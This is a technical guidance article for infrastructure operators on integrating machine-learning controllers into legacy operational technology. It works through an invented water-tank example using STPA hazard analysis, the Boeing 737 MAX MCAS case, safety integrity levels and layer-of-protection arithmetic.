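# Adding machine learning to existing infrastructure safely: design guidelines for operators

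## What is being connected to what

Water utilities, power grids, heating networks and process plants depend on operational technology (OT), the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Most of it follows rules that an engineer wrote years ago, such as starting a pump when a level falls below a set point or opening a valve when pressure rises too high. Some operators, the organisations that run this infrastructure, are now adding software that chooses control actions using a model fitted to data. Such a learned controller can cut energy bills or make better use of storage. It also sends commands to physical pumps and valves, many of which are far older than the software.

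Engineers have used machine learning in critical infrastructure for many years, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. Most of the uses the document lists produce a forecast or a warning, which is a step short of letting the output operate a pump.

### A site from the bottom up

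Every site has sensors, which measure a temperature, a flow or a level, and actuators (valves, breakers, motors), which change it. These make up level 0, the bottom layer of the Purdue model, a map of industrial networks that engineers still use to describe where equipment or software belongs on a site.

Level 1 holds the local controllers. These are usually programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that repeatedly run a short program to read the sensors, compare the readings with their targets and switch the actuators. Level 2 supervises these controllers. A water company with pumping stations scattered across a district has a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, while a refinery or power station on a single site more often has a distributed control system. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023),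 describes a control centre that polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new targets when needed. Level 2 also includes the control-room screens, which staff use to watch the plant, adjust it and take over by hand.

Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings that is a natural source of training data. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, with their purchasing, billing and planning systems. Electricity prices usually arrive at these upper levels, while the pumps are at level 0, so a controller that responds to prices has to connect layers that designers once kept separate.

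Levels 0 and 1 are connected mostly by feedback control. A sensor reports a measurement, the controller compares it with a setpoint (the target value), and an actuator moves the process towards the setpoint. The next measurement shows the effect. Engineers call this a closed loop. In an open loop, the equipment follows settings fixed in advance, whatever the result. In manual mode, a person controls the equipment.

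The standard continuous version is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. If e is the error, meaning the setpoint minus the measurement, the controller's output is

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

A valve under PID control responds to how far off the temperature is now, how much error has built up, and how quickly the error is changing. An engineer tunes three constants that set how strongly the valve responds to each. Tanks often use a cruder method, in which the pump starts at a low level and stops at a high one. The gap between the two levels keeps the pump from switching on and off every few minutes.

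Loops also nest, with one loop supplying the setpoint of another. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulatory layer, mostly PID, that holds process variables at their setpoints, and a scheduling layer above it that moves the setpoints for economic reasons. Researchers have tried learned controllers in both. A learned controller in the scheduling layer changes the setpoints and leaves the existing loop to track them, while one in the regulatory layer can move the valve directly.

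Many sites have a further set of equipment, the safety functions, whose only job is to stop a dangerous state from becoming harm.

### Why old equipment resists change

Operators can rarely design the plant and the learned controller together, though that would be simpler. They usually have to add the controller to a brownfield site, which is what engineers call an installation that is already in place and running.

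NIST puts the lifetime of operational technology components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for ordinary office computing. Many of the processes run continuously, so operators have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead and usually can't reboot a device just to see whether that helps. Both the vendor and the operator need to test software updates thoroughly before installation. The devices may lack the memory to run additional software. Support often comes from a single vendor, who may withdraw it if the operator installs third-party software, including a learned controller from an outside supplier, without approval.

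Devices exchange readings and commands using protocols, many of which are proprietary. Many older protocols don't check who sent a message. Secure versions have existed for over two decades but are not widely used, according to February 2026 CISA guidance reported by MeriTalk, a US government-technology news site. An earlier practical problem for a learned controller is getting usable data, since older equipment often lacks standard data formats and tends to have few sensors. For example, a tank that starts its pumps at a fixed level needs only one level measurement, so operators had no reason to buy flow meters for every outlet.

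Finally, the drawings may be wrong. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) notes in *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* that brownfield systems often change from their original designs, and that where nobody managed those changes formally, probably only experienced staff know about them. Scanning the network to find the changes can freeze or crash old devices. People who understand a product also become scarce after its manufacturer drops it, as the NCSC notes in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*.

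The learned controller usually runs alongside the existing programmable logic controller (PLC) or on top of it. The PLC stays in place, and the new software communicates with it.

### What a learned controller is

A person can read the rules in an existing controller. If the program starts the pumps at 2.5 m, an engineer can read that line and know for certain what happens at 2.4 m. A learned controller instead combines a model fitted to logged data or to a simulator, an objective to maximise or minimise, and a procedure that finds actions scoring well on that objective, so nobody writes a rule for when the pumps start.

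Supervised learning is the more familiar way to fit a model. The algorithm takes past examples with the right answers attached, such as the temperature and time of day together with the electricity that customers then used, and adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those answers. The fitted model then makes predictions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two tools that the Texas grid operator currently uses, one that forecasts storage charge and large flexible loads and one that detects anomalies in market prices, neither of which controls equipment. A forecast becomes part of a controller when an optimiser acts on it. In *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, Kley-Holsteg (2026) fitted forecasts of water consumption and electricity prices to several years of data, including operating records from a German water supplier, and passed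 them to an optimiser that chose which pumps to run. In a numerical study on data from 2025, the best policy cost up to 9% less than one that ignored prices, with a somewhat higher but deliberately limited operational risk.

Reinforcement learning produces the actions directly. The software tries an action, observes what it cost and what state the plant moved to, and repeats this many times. What it ends up with is a policy, a mapping from the state of the plant to an action, that aims for the lowest total cost over time. One common method estimates a number Q for each action u in each state x:

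Q(x, u) = expected value of [ c + γ · min Q(x′, u′) ]

Here c is the cost of the next time step, x′ is the state at the end of it, and the minimum is taken over the actions u′ available in that state. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, reduces the weight of later costs. The policy picks the action with the lowest Q. A controller can therefore learn to pump when pumping is expensive, because Q already includes the cost of having an emptier tank an hour later. Early in training the software tries many bad actions, which is a good reason to start in a simulator. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage scheme like this, with long training on an approximate model followed by further training on the real process.

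With many possible states, a neural network usually stores the estimates, and the network is a large collection of fitted numbers. An engineer can feed it a tank level and see which action comes out. There is no line to read that covers all levels. ERCOT describes power-system experts as hesitant to trust such black boxes where reliability is crucial, and surveys techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Those help a person understand a decision, but they don't turn the network back into a rule. (Some fitted models are legible. A small decision tree is just a chain of if-then questions.)

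The resulting behaviour can look odd to people who know the plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with the existing rules on an industrial energy system. The learned controller kept the active storage switched on permanently, often flipped it between charging and discharging, and never used the second combined heat and power unit. Over 90 simulated days this was cheaper, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8 for the rules. Over three days on the real plant, it cost 8.6 against 8.3, and the deviation used to measure security of supply was 3.5 K against 1.1 K. Three days is a short trial, and the cost difference may well be noise, but the threefold gap in supply quality is harder to dismiss. Simulated results for a system closer to a town's waterworks look better. In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a learned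 pump controller beat the default tank-level rules at meeting consumption without overflow, over 20 runs of a simulated residential network.

Language-model assistants are a separate category, though news coverage tends to lump them in with other machine learning. They take in text and produce text, usually with some deliberate randomness, so the same question can get two different answers. According to CISA, they typically run on business networks, where they work on documents or exported data, and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. But that separation is already weakening. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) describes a design for the urban drainage system of Chaohu, China, in which a reinforcement-learning model proposes pump actions. A language model then proposes corrections to those actions, based on rainfall warnings, live measurements and the written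 control rules. The corrections range from leaving the pumps alone to emergency intervention. A language model in that position is part of the control path and needs the same scrutiny as any other controller.

### The example tank

The calculations from here on use one invented example. All of a town's water passes through a single tank, which stands above the town and feeds the mains by gravity. Its floor area is 500 m², so each metre of depth holds 500 m³, and it overflows at 5.8 m. Two pumps deliver 600 m³/h each. Consumption runs from 300 to 900 m³/h.

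The level changes by inflow minus consumption, divided by the floor area:

| Pumps running | Level change at 300 m³/h consumption | Level change at 900 m³/h consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 m per hour | −1.8 m per hour |
| 1 | +0.6 m per hour | −0.6 m per hour |
| 2 | +1.8 m per hour | +0.6 m per hour |

One pump alone can't keep up with peak consumption.

The existing controller starts both pumps when the water level in the tank falls to 2.5 m and stops them when it reaches 4.5 m. At peak consumption the tank falls through that band in about 67 minutes and takes 3 hours 20 minutes to refill. In the quietest hours it takes 3 hours 20 minutes to fall and about 67 minutes to refill. A hard-wired switch at 1.0 m starts every available pump, regardless of any computer's commands. At that level the tank holds 500 m³, enough for 33 minutes of peak consumption if no pump responds.

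The learned controller decides every 5 minutes whether to run no pumps, one or both, and its objective is to lower the electricity bill. The water level can change by at most 15 cm between decisions. The controller saves money by filling the tank when electricity is cheap and letting the level fall when it is expensive, so it can save more if it is allowed a wider range of levels. But the water in the tank is also the town's reserve. At 2.5 m, where the old rule would start the pumps, the tank holds enough for 83 minutes of peak consumption. If the controller waits for a cheaper hour and lets the level fall to 1.5 m, the tank holds enough for only 50 minutes.

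Kley-Holsteg uses this kind of calculation to set the lower limits of his storage. He assumes that inflow stops completely, averages the worst 5% of consumption forecasts, and requires enough water to supply that consumption for one hour in normal operation, with 45 minutes as the critical limit. If peak consumption of 900 m³/h is used for that average, the limits for the example tank would be 1.8 m and 1.35 m.

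The harm to avoid is an empty tank. Customers notice little as the water level falls, because a metre of depth adds only about 1.4 pounds per square inch (psi) of pressure. When the tank runs dry, the mains lose the pressure that keeps contaminants out. *Protecting Water Quality Through Distribution System Pressure Management* (2021), a fact sheet from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists cracks, holes and cross-connections, where drinking-water pipes join another source, as ways in. Most US states set a lower limit of 20 psi so that firefighters have enough pressure. EPA's *Loss of Pressure in Drinking Water Systems*, guidance for Wyoming and for tribal lands in its Region 8, treats anything below 20 psi as a loss of pressure, with a high potential for faecal contamination. If the loss is likely to last more than an hour, the utility has to tell its customers at once to boil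 their water. The advisory stays in force until samples have come back safe on two consecutive days and the agency agrees to lift it.

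## How a learned controller creates new hazards

The example tank can run dry even when all the sensors, pumps and software work as intended. Suppose one pump is out for planned maintenance, and the learned controller has let the level fall to 1.5 m while electricity is expensive. Consumption then rises to 900 m³/h. The controller starts the remaining pump, which delivers only 600 m³/h, so the level keeps falling by 0.6 m per hour. The hard-wired switch at 1.0 m has no effect, because the only available pump is already running. If the peak lasts two and a half hours, the tank empties.

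### Hazard, failure, risk and poor performance

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as illness, injury or property damage. For the tank, the hazard is holding too little water to outlast a pump outage. This may not cause a loss, since the peak may be short or the pump may come back. The definition separates what the operator can control (the level) from what it can't (a hot evening, a house fire). It also excludes states the plant needs to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, but Leveson and Thomas don't count flight as a hazard, because otherwise nobody would build aircraft.

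A failure is a component that stops doing its job. If a pump motor burns out when the tank level is 4.5 m and the town is using 300 m³/h, that is a failure, but the town still has seven and a half hours of water, so there is no hazard yet. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Poor performance raises costs or reduces comfort without making harm more likely. In the three-day industrial energy trial, the learned controller's slightly higher cost was poor performance. Whether its larger supply deviation was also a hazard depends on what the site needed the energy for.

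Leveson and Thomas collect cases in which things went wrong although no component failed. In one, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When ferries carried the cars, the devices disabled the cars, which blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. In a more expensive case, the Mars Polar Lander's software was supposed to shut down the descent engines on landing, but the legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded, and the software stopped the engines 40 m above the surface.

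In most older methods of hazard analysis, analysts start from components, work out how each could fail, and combine the probabilities. That works well for pump motors, which fail more or less at random. Software built to a flawed requirement does the same wrong thing every time the triggering conditions occur, so a failure probability describes it badly.

### Working through the tank with STPA

The handbook's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses and works back to the commands that could cause them.

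The first step is to name the losses and hazards. For the tank, the losses are illness from contaminated water, a fire without water to fight it, and flood damage. One hazard is the water level falling below 1.35 m, Kley-Holsteg's critical limit, which equals 45 minutes of peak consumption. Another is an overflow, which occurs at 5.8 m. Each hazard is then restated as a constraint, such as "the tank must hold at least 45 minutes of peak consumption". Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage because doing so tends to exclude better ones.

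The next step is to draw a diagram of the control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up. Control-room staff are at the top, followed by the learned controller, the PLC, and the pumps and water. Each controller bases its commands on a process model, which is its representation of the plant. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same equipment. The tank has this flaw as soon as the operator connects the new software. At 2.4 m, the PLC's old rule is to run both pumps, while the learned controller may be commanding neither to run.

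The third step lists unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe because the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. According to Leveson and Thomas, these four types cover every case, with wrong amounts and wrong directions counted under "wrongly given". For the command "run both pumps", with both in working order, the entries could look like this:

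| Type | Context on the tank | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Level 1.5 m, consumption 900 m³/h, no pump running | Below 1.35 m in 5 minutes |
| Wrongly given | Level 5.7 m, consumption 300 m³/h | Overflow in just over 3 minutes |
| Wrong time | Consumption 900 m³/h, start 40 minutes after the level passes 2.5 m | Level already at 1.3 m |
| Wrong duration | Consumption 900 m³/h, both pumps stop after raising the level from 1.6 m to 1.9 m | Below 1.35 m about 18 minutes later |

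The first two entries are a problem for a controller that decides every 5 minutes, because the tank can go from acceptable to hazardous before the next decision. The first entry still belongs in the analysis despite the hard-wired switch at 1.0 m, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work or may not be enough, as when the pump is out for maintenance.

The last step is to identify why each unsafe command might occur and why a safe command might have no effect. The controller's hardware may fail, its algorithm may be wrong, or its process model may not match the plant. In the opening example, the learned controller let the level fall as if two pumps were available. If the maintenance plan exists only on a whiteboard, the software has no signal showing that fewer are available. The handbook also warns about algorithms that treat earlier commands as having taken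 effect. A controller that counts a pump as running because it sent the start command will be wrong whenever the breaker has tripped.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so an operator may want to discount this claim a little. STPA produces no probabilities, so the operator has to decide which scenarios to spend money on first. Its practical advantage for a learned controller is that the table describes commands and circumstances, so engineers can fill it in without being able to interpret the neural network.

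### What learning adds

Some entries in such a table would apply to any software that runs pumps. Fitting a controller to data and an objective makes certain causes more likely.

One hazard is an objective that omits something everyone at the site took for granted. Nobody at the waterworks needed to write down that pumps shouldn't start every ten minutes, because the old rule made it impossible. The water level takes at least 3 hours 20 minutes to fall from 4.5 m to 2.5 m and rise again, so under that rule each pump starts at most about seven times a day. The learned controller can change its command every 5 minutes. If its objective includes only the electricity bill, nothing discourages six starts an hour, which is 20 times the old maximum, and frequent starts overheat large motors. Engineers can add a penalty for each start or a minimum running time, but only if they anticipate the problem.

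A more persistent problem is that the savings come from operating close to the limits. For example, on an evening with steady consumption of 600 m³/h, one pump exactly holds the level. At 18:00 the tank is at 4.5 m, and electricity gets cheaper at 22:00. The old rule lets the level fall to 2.5 m by 19:40, runs both pumps until 21:20, and leaves 3.7 m in the tank at 22:00. A learned controller with a lower limit of 1.5 m saves money by running no pumps until 20:30, then holding the level at 1.5 m with one pump and starting the second at 22:00. By then it has pumped 1,100 m³ less at the evening price than the old rule, so the tank holds that much less water and its level is 2.2 m lower.

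So the saving is the missing reserve, priced at the difference between the two tariffs:

saving = 500 · Δh · k · (p_evening − p_night)

Here Δh is the depth given up when the price changes, k is the electricity needed to pump one cubic metre, and the two p's are the prices. With 0.3 kWh per cubic metre and a price difference of 10 cents, the evening's saving is €33. The saving is linear in Δh, so every further centimetre saves the same amount and the cheapest plan lowers the tank all the way to the limit. In the example, the tank spends 3 hours 10 minutes below 2.5 m, whereas under the old rule the level rises back above 2.5 m almost as soon as it falls below it. Engineers may have chosen 1.5 m as a rare worst case, but the optimiser reaches it on normal evenings. A penalty that rises as the reserve shrinks would make the controller stop earlier.

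Working near the limit makes other faults more dangerous because it leaves less room for error. If the level sensor reads 0.6 m too high, the old rule starts the pumps at a true level of 1.9 m, with 63 minutes of peak consumption left. With the same fault, a learned controller that holds the displayed level at 1.5 m would let the true level fall to 0.9 m, or 30 minutes, and only the hard-wired switch would prevent this.

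A learned controller can also receive inputs unlike its training data. Suppose the data covers only consumption between 300 and 900 m³/h, and a burst main raises the outflow to 1,500 m³/h. With the pumps off, the level now falls 25 cm between decisions. The old rule still starts both pumps at 2.5 m because it uses only the level. The learned policy calculates an action for a combination of inputs outside its data, and nothing in the fitting ensures that the action is good. CISA lists data that the training set didn't represent among the causes of declining accuracy, and notes that changing the production process can also reduce accuracy.

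### A new function on an old airframe

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of adding a control function to an old design. The function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was a fixed control law with conditions that an engineer could read, and it did not use machine learning.

The 737 was first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The MAX version had larger engines, which affected its handling when the nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. This also kept the handling close enough to the previous model's that pilots would need no simulator training, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.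 MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The sensor feeding MCAS read about 21° too high. An engineer had installed the sensor the day before, and a repair shop had most likely calibrated it wrongly. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they let go.

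Boeing had analysed unwanted MCAS commands beforehand. Its original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6°, and after flight tests it raised the limit to 2.5°, out of a possible 4.2° nose-down. KNKT found that the simulator tests behind the hazard assessment covered only the 0.6° movement and didn't include a false sensor reading as the cause. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", a category that did not require it to trace how a single fault could cause the hazard. KNKT concluded that a more severe rating should have ruled out relying on one sensor.

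The change also removed an older protection. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to push the nose down while pilots were pulling back, so Boeing disabled that cut-out whenever MCAS was active. An operator at the waterworks would do much the same by switching off the 2.5 m start rule because it kept reducing the savings.

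The Lion Air pilots had no way of knowing about any of this. Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight manual because it worked automatically, and the US regulator agreed. A warning that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard, but a software error made it work only with an optional display, which Lion Air, like about 80% of airlines, had not chosen.

A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to false sensor data, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that an impact, most likely with a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information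 on MCAS to every airline flying the MAX four months before the crash. Missing documentation is therefore a much stronger criticism in the first crash than in the second.

Even in the first crash, MCAS wasn't the only cause. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, and KNKT also criticises the maintenance and the coordination between the pilots. The pilots also had much less time than waterworks staff, who usually have most of an hour to respond to a problem with a tank. But the same sequence of engineering decisions can occur at a waterworks. If an operator analyses a learned controller with a lower limit of 2.0 m and later lowers the limit to 1.5 m, the old analysis no longer describes the plant.

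### The accident record

There is much less evidence on learned controllers in infrastructure. CISA lists possible effects of each risk, such as false alarms that distract staff or cause needless shutdowns, but gives no accident rate. The worse supply in the industrial energy trial does not count as an accident.

Near misses easily go unrecorded, so having none on file doesn't mean that none occurred. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They needed 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations to find that cutting power to the stabiliser motor solved the problem. According to KNKT, the captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings but left out the stall warning and how difficult the aircraft was to control. The duty manager took it for a routine fault, and the safety department didn't process the report until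 the next working day. Similarly, if a waterworks tank drops to 1.1 m and recovers, staff may well log the low-level alarm without mentioning the software that caused the drop.

Even a complete record with no accidents is weak evidence of safety until it is long. If an event hasn't happened in N hours of operation, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. KNKT estimates that the MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours by the time of the first crash. Even if those hours had been accident-free, the true rate could have been as high as 6 accidents per million hours. The standard KNKT cites for a hazardous failure is 1 per 10 million flight hours, which is 60 times stricter. If ten waterworks ran learned controllers for a year without an accident, operators could rule out only rates above about 0.3 per site per year. That record would be far too short to show that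 learned controllers are safe, or that they are worse than the rules they replace.

### Hazards the existing controller already has

The tank's old rule also has hazards. If the level sensor sticks at 3.0 m, the rule never starts a pump, and at peak consumption the true level falls from there to 1.0 m in about 67 minutes. Software that also tracks consumption could detect that the reading should have dropped 15 cm in 5 minutes but hasn't moved. An engineer could add that check to the PLC without machine learning.

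Forecasting is a better argument for the learned controller. With one pump out and a five-hour peak of 900 m³/h ahead, the tank will lose 3.0 m. The old rule ignores the time of day, so the level may be at 2.5 m when the peak begins, and the tank would then run dry after 4 hours 10 minutes. A controller that forecasts the peak and receives a signal that the pump is out could fill the tank to 5.0 m beforehand and still have 2.0 m at the end. The simulated residential network mentioned earlier also supports this argument.

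A controller using the same forecast can therefore raise the level before a dangerous evening or lower it to save €33, depending on the objective and limits the engineers set. An operator can compare the two controllers fairly by filling in the STPA table for each. The old rule would get an entry under "not given" for the stuck sensor and one under "wrong time" for starting the pumps too late to prepare for the peak.

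## Keeping safety functions independent of the learned controller

When the level in the example tank falls to 1.0 m, the hard-wired switch starts every available pump, regardless of which controller is in use. Engineers usually add a learned controller to an old plant without changing equipment like this, and rely on that equipment to catch the controller's mistakes. They can calculate how much protection this gives with simple arithmetic, but a learned controller can violate the assumptions behind the calculation.

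### Safety functions and integrity levels

The switch is a safety function, which means its purpose is to reach or keep a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. This definition comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety electronics, and reappears in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469. The switch protects the town against an empty tank but not an overflow.

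Functional safety is the part of a site's safety that depends on such functions working. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) limits the term to active systems that use electrical or electronic technology to respond to a hazardous situation. A larger tank would also make the town safer, but the term doesn't cover it because it is a passive measure.

A safety function spends most of its life waiting. An occasion on which it has to act is a demand, and engineers measure its quality by its probability of failure on demand (PFD). With a PFD of 0.01, the switch fails on 1 demand in 100. The rate of harmful events is then

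harm rate = demand rate × PFD

For functions that rarely have to act, IEC 61508 sorts PFDs into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Fails on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

A higher level also means stricter rules for hardware, software and working procedures. Lundteigen explains that a calculated PFD leaves out some types of failure and is based on uncertain data, so the number alone is not enough.

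The PFD depends partly on how often staff test the switch. Suppose the switch fails unnoticed once every 50 years on average, and staff test it once a year. Each fault then lasts half a year on average before a test finds it, so the switch is out of action 1% of the time. If staff test it every two years, the PFD doubles to 2%.

Two protections are independent if the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail, and if the event that caused the demand has not damaged either of them. An engineer can multiply their probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) only if both conditions hold.

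### Three uses of AI around safety functions

The ISO/IEC report covers three uses of AI. Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, for example by replacing the tank's switch with a neural network that decides when to start the pumps in an emergency. They can let AI control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, in which case the learned controller runs the pumps and the switch stays as it was. They can also use AI to help design and develop safety functions.

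AI used as a design tool does not control the pumps. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) suggests using AI assistants to look for conflicting assumptions in a hazard analysis or to help classify failure reports. An engineer still has to check the output, because an error in the analysis can leave a gap in the protection.

Putting AI inside the safety function is hard to do under present standards. According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit it. An AI system's specification is implicit in its training data, nobody can review the result line by line as they would ordinary code, and its behaviour may be unexpected if the data was incomplete. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI inside safety functions only "in rare cases", and list extra steps, such as data preparation and monitoring for drift, that existing functional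 safety standards don't cover. (ISO/IEC TS 22440, a follow-on specification, is to add requirements.)

Most old plants therefore end up with conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment. This arrangement is also practical because the switch is already installed and staff know how to test it. It also means that nobody has to prove the learned controller can handle every emergency, although the controller still has to save money in normal operation.

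### The tank, layer by layer

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate the combined effect of several protections. They choose one harmful event, estimate how often a sequence leading to it begins, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails.

HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the method to petrol tanks, where the danger is overfilling. Something counts as a layer only if it is effective, independent and can be checked regularly. To be effective, a layer has to detect the problem, determine what to do and act in time. A low-level alarm only detects the problem, so the layer consists of the alarm, the person who responds and the pump that person starts.

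For the example tank, the harmful event is running dry. Suppose the existing controller causes a demand 0.1 times a year, the alarm and staff response fail 1 time in 10, and the switch fails 1 time in 100:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is once in 10,000 years. Suppose a learned controller runs the tank closer to its limit and causes 0.5 demands a year. The table also covers the case where the alarm uses the same level sensor as the controller and so gets no credit.

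| Arrangement | Demands per year | Alarm and staff fail | Switch fails | Tank runs dry, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Learned controller | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Learned controller, alarm on the same sensor | 0.5 | no credit | 1 in 100 | 5 in 1,000 |

The risk in the bottom row is 50 times that in the top row, although nobody has touched the switch.

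The bottom row is deliberately pessimistic, because sharing a sensor only disables the alarm when the sensor itself is at fault. If sensor faults cause 0.1 of the demands and bad decisions cause the other 0.4, the rate is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0014 per year

HSE accepts this finer analysis if engineers study in detail how each component can fail. Some companies find that too difficult, so they give a shared layer no credit.

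The operator compares the result with a target. HSE's risk matrix for petrol tanks starts at 1 in 10,000 per year, and at that rate the risk of even a single death is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. An empty water tank is more likely to make people ill than to kill them, so a waterworks might accept a higher rate. But at 5 in 1,000 per year, one tank would run dry once in 200 years on average, and a company with 50 such tanks would expect one to run dry every four years.

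### How much credit a control system can get

IEC 61511, the version of the standard for owners of process plants, limits the reliability engineers can claim for an ordinary control system. HSE explains that when failures of the control system can cause demands, engineers can't assume a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour unless the system meets the whole standard. That is about 0.09 failures in a year of 8,760 hours. The 0.1 in the table is therefore close to the lowest rate allowed, and even 30 years without a demand would not justify going below the limit.

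An ordinary control system used as a protection can reduce risk by a factor of 10 at most. Ed Marszal, who sits on one of the committees behind the standard, explains in a January 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis, that under the current edition engineers can credit only one protection that runs through the control system if that system caused the demand. They can credit two if something else caused it, such as a pump failure.

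If the learned controller, the PLC and the alarm at the waterworks are all parts of the control system, then under this limit the operator can credit the PLC's old start rule or the alarm as a layer of protection, but not both. The same applies to a software monitor inside the control system that takes over when the learned controller behaves incorrectly. The old rule and the monitor may still be worth having, but adding them leaves the calculated risk at 5 in 10,000.

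The table may overstate the hard-wired switch's reliability. HSE allows a risk reduction factor of no more than 10 for instrumented protection that doesn't comply with IEC 61511, and a switch installed decades ago may well have no design records or test history. If we assume the switch fails 1 time in 10, every result in the table becomes ten times worse, and the bottom row rises to 5 in 100, or once in 20 years. An operator should check the switch's records before debating the learned controller's accuracy.

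### "It can only cost money"

People who propose a learned controller often argue that its mistakes can only cost money because the safety functions are independent. Imubit, which sells AI for process plants, similarly claims that its software's recommendations stay within certified limits and that the safety layer "operates independently".

The argument assumes that every hazard has a safety function, that demands on those functions do not become more frequent, that nobody bypasses the protections, and that the controller and the protections share no sensors, actuators, power supplies or networks. Even if all four assumptions hold, the switch still fails 1 time in 100, so the conclusion is only that the learned controller is no more dangerous than the old one. That would be a good result for the operator, but each assumption needs checking.

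At the example waterworks, not every hazard is covered, because nothing independent of the controller stops the pumps before the tank overflows at 5.8 m. This mattered less under the old rule, which stopped pumping at 4.5 m, but a learned controller that fills the tank ahead of a peak will work much closer to the top. The operator should add a high-level cut-off before introducing the learned controller.

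Pump failures are a bigger gap, because the alarm response and the switch both work by starting pumps. Under HSE's guidance, a layer doesn't count if it relies on the pump whose failure caused the problem. One pump alone can't keep up with peak consumption, so nothing in the table helps during an outage. If a peak long enough to empty the tank coincides with a pump outage once in 50 years, that adds 0.02 events a year, 200 times the figure in the top row of the table.

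Omissions like this are common. A review of LOPA studies for HSE found that they had not identified all the initiating events, so they may have underestimated how often the protections would have to act. The risk to the town depends on all the causes combined, and looking at them one at a time makes it easier to miss some. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, examines the alternative of analysing all the causes together.

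**A learned controller can change how often the safety function is needed.** The ISO/IEC report also grades AI by how closely it is involved with safety. Level D is for AI that has no effect on a safety function because it is sufficiently segregated and its behaviour is sufficiently controlled. Level C is for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and the report gives the example of AI that raises or lowers the demand rate. The independence argument treats the learned controller as level D. But a controller that saves money by holding less water belongs in level C, however well engineers have separated the wiring, because it can change the demand rate.

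If the assumed demand rate is wrong, so is the calculated rate of hazardous events. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, calculates that hazardous events can exceed the tolerable rate by nearly ten times if demands are more frequent than the designers assumed, even though the safety function meets its own target. It also notes that process industries have no way to validate the assumed rate before operation. The first year of operation may not reveal an error either, because a controller that causes 0.5 demands a year on average has a 61% chance of causing none in that year. Staff would learn more by recording the lowest level each day and comparing it with the old controller's record.

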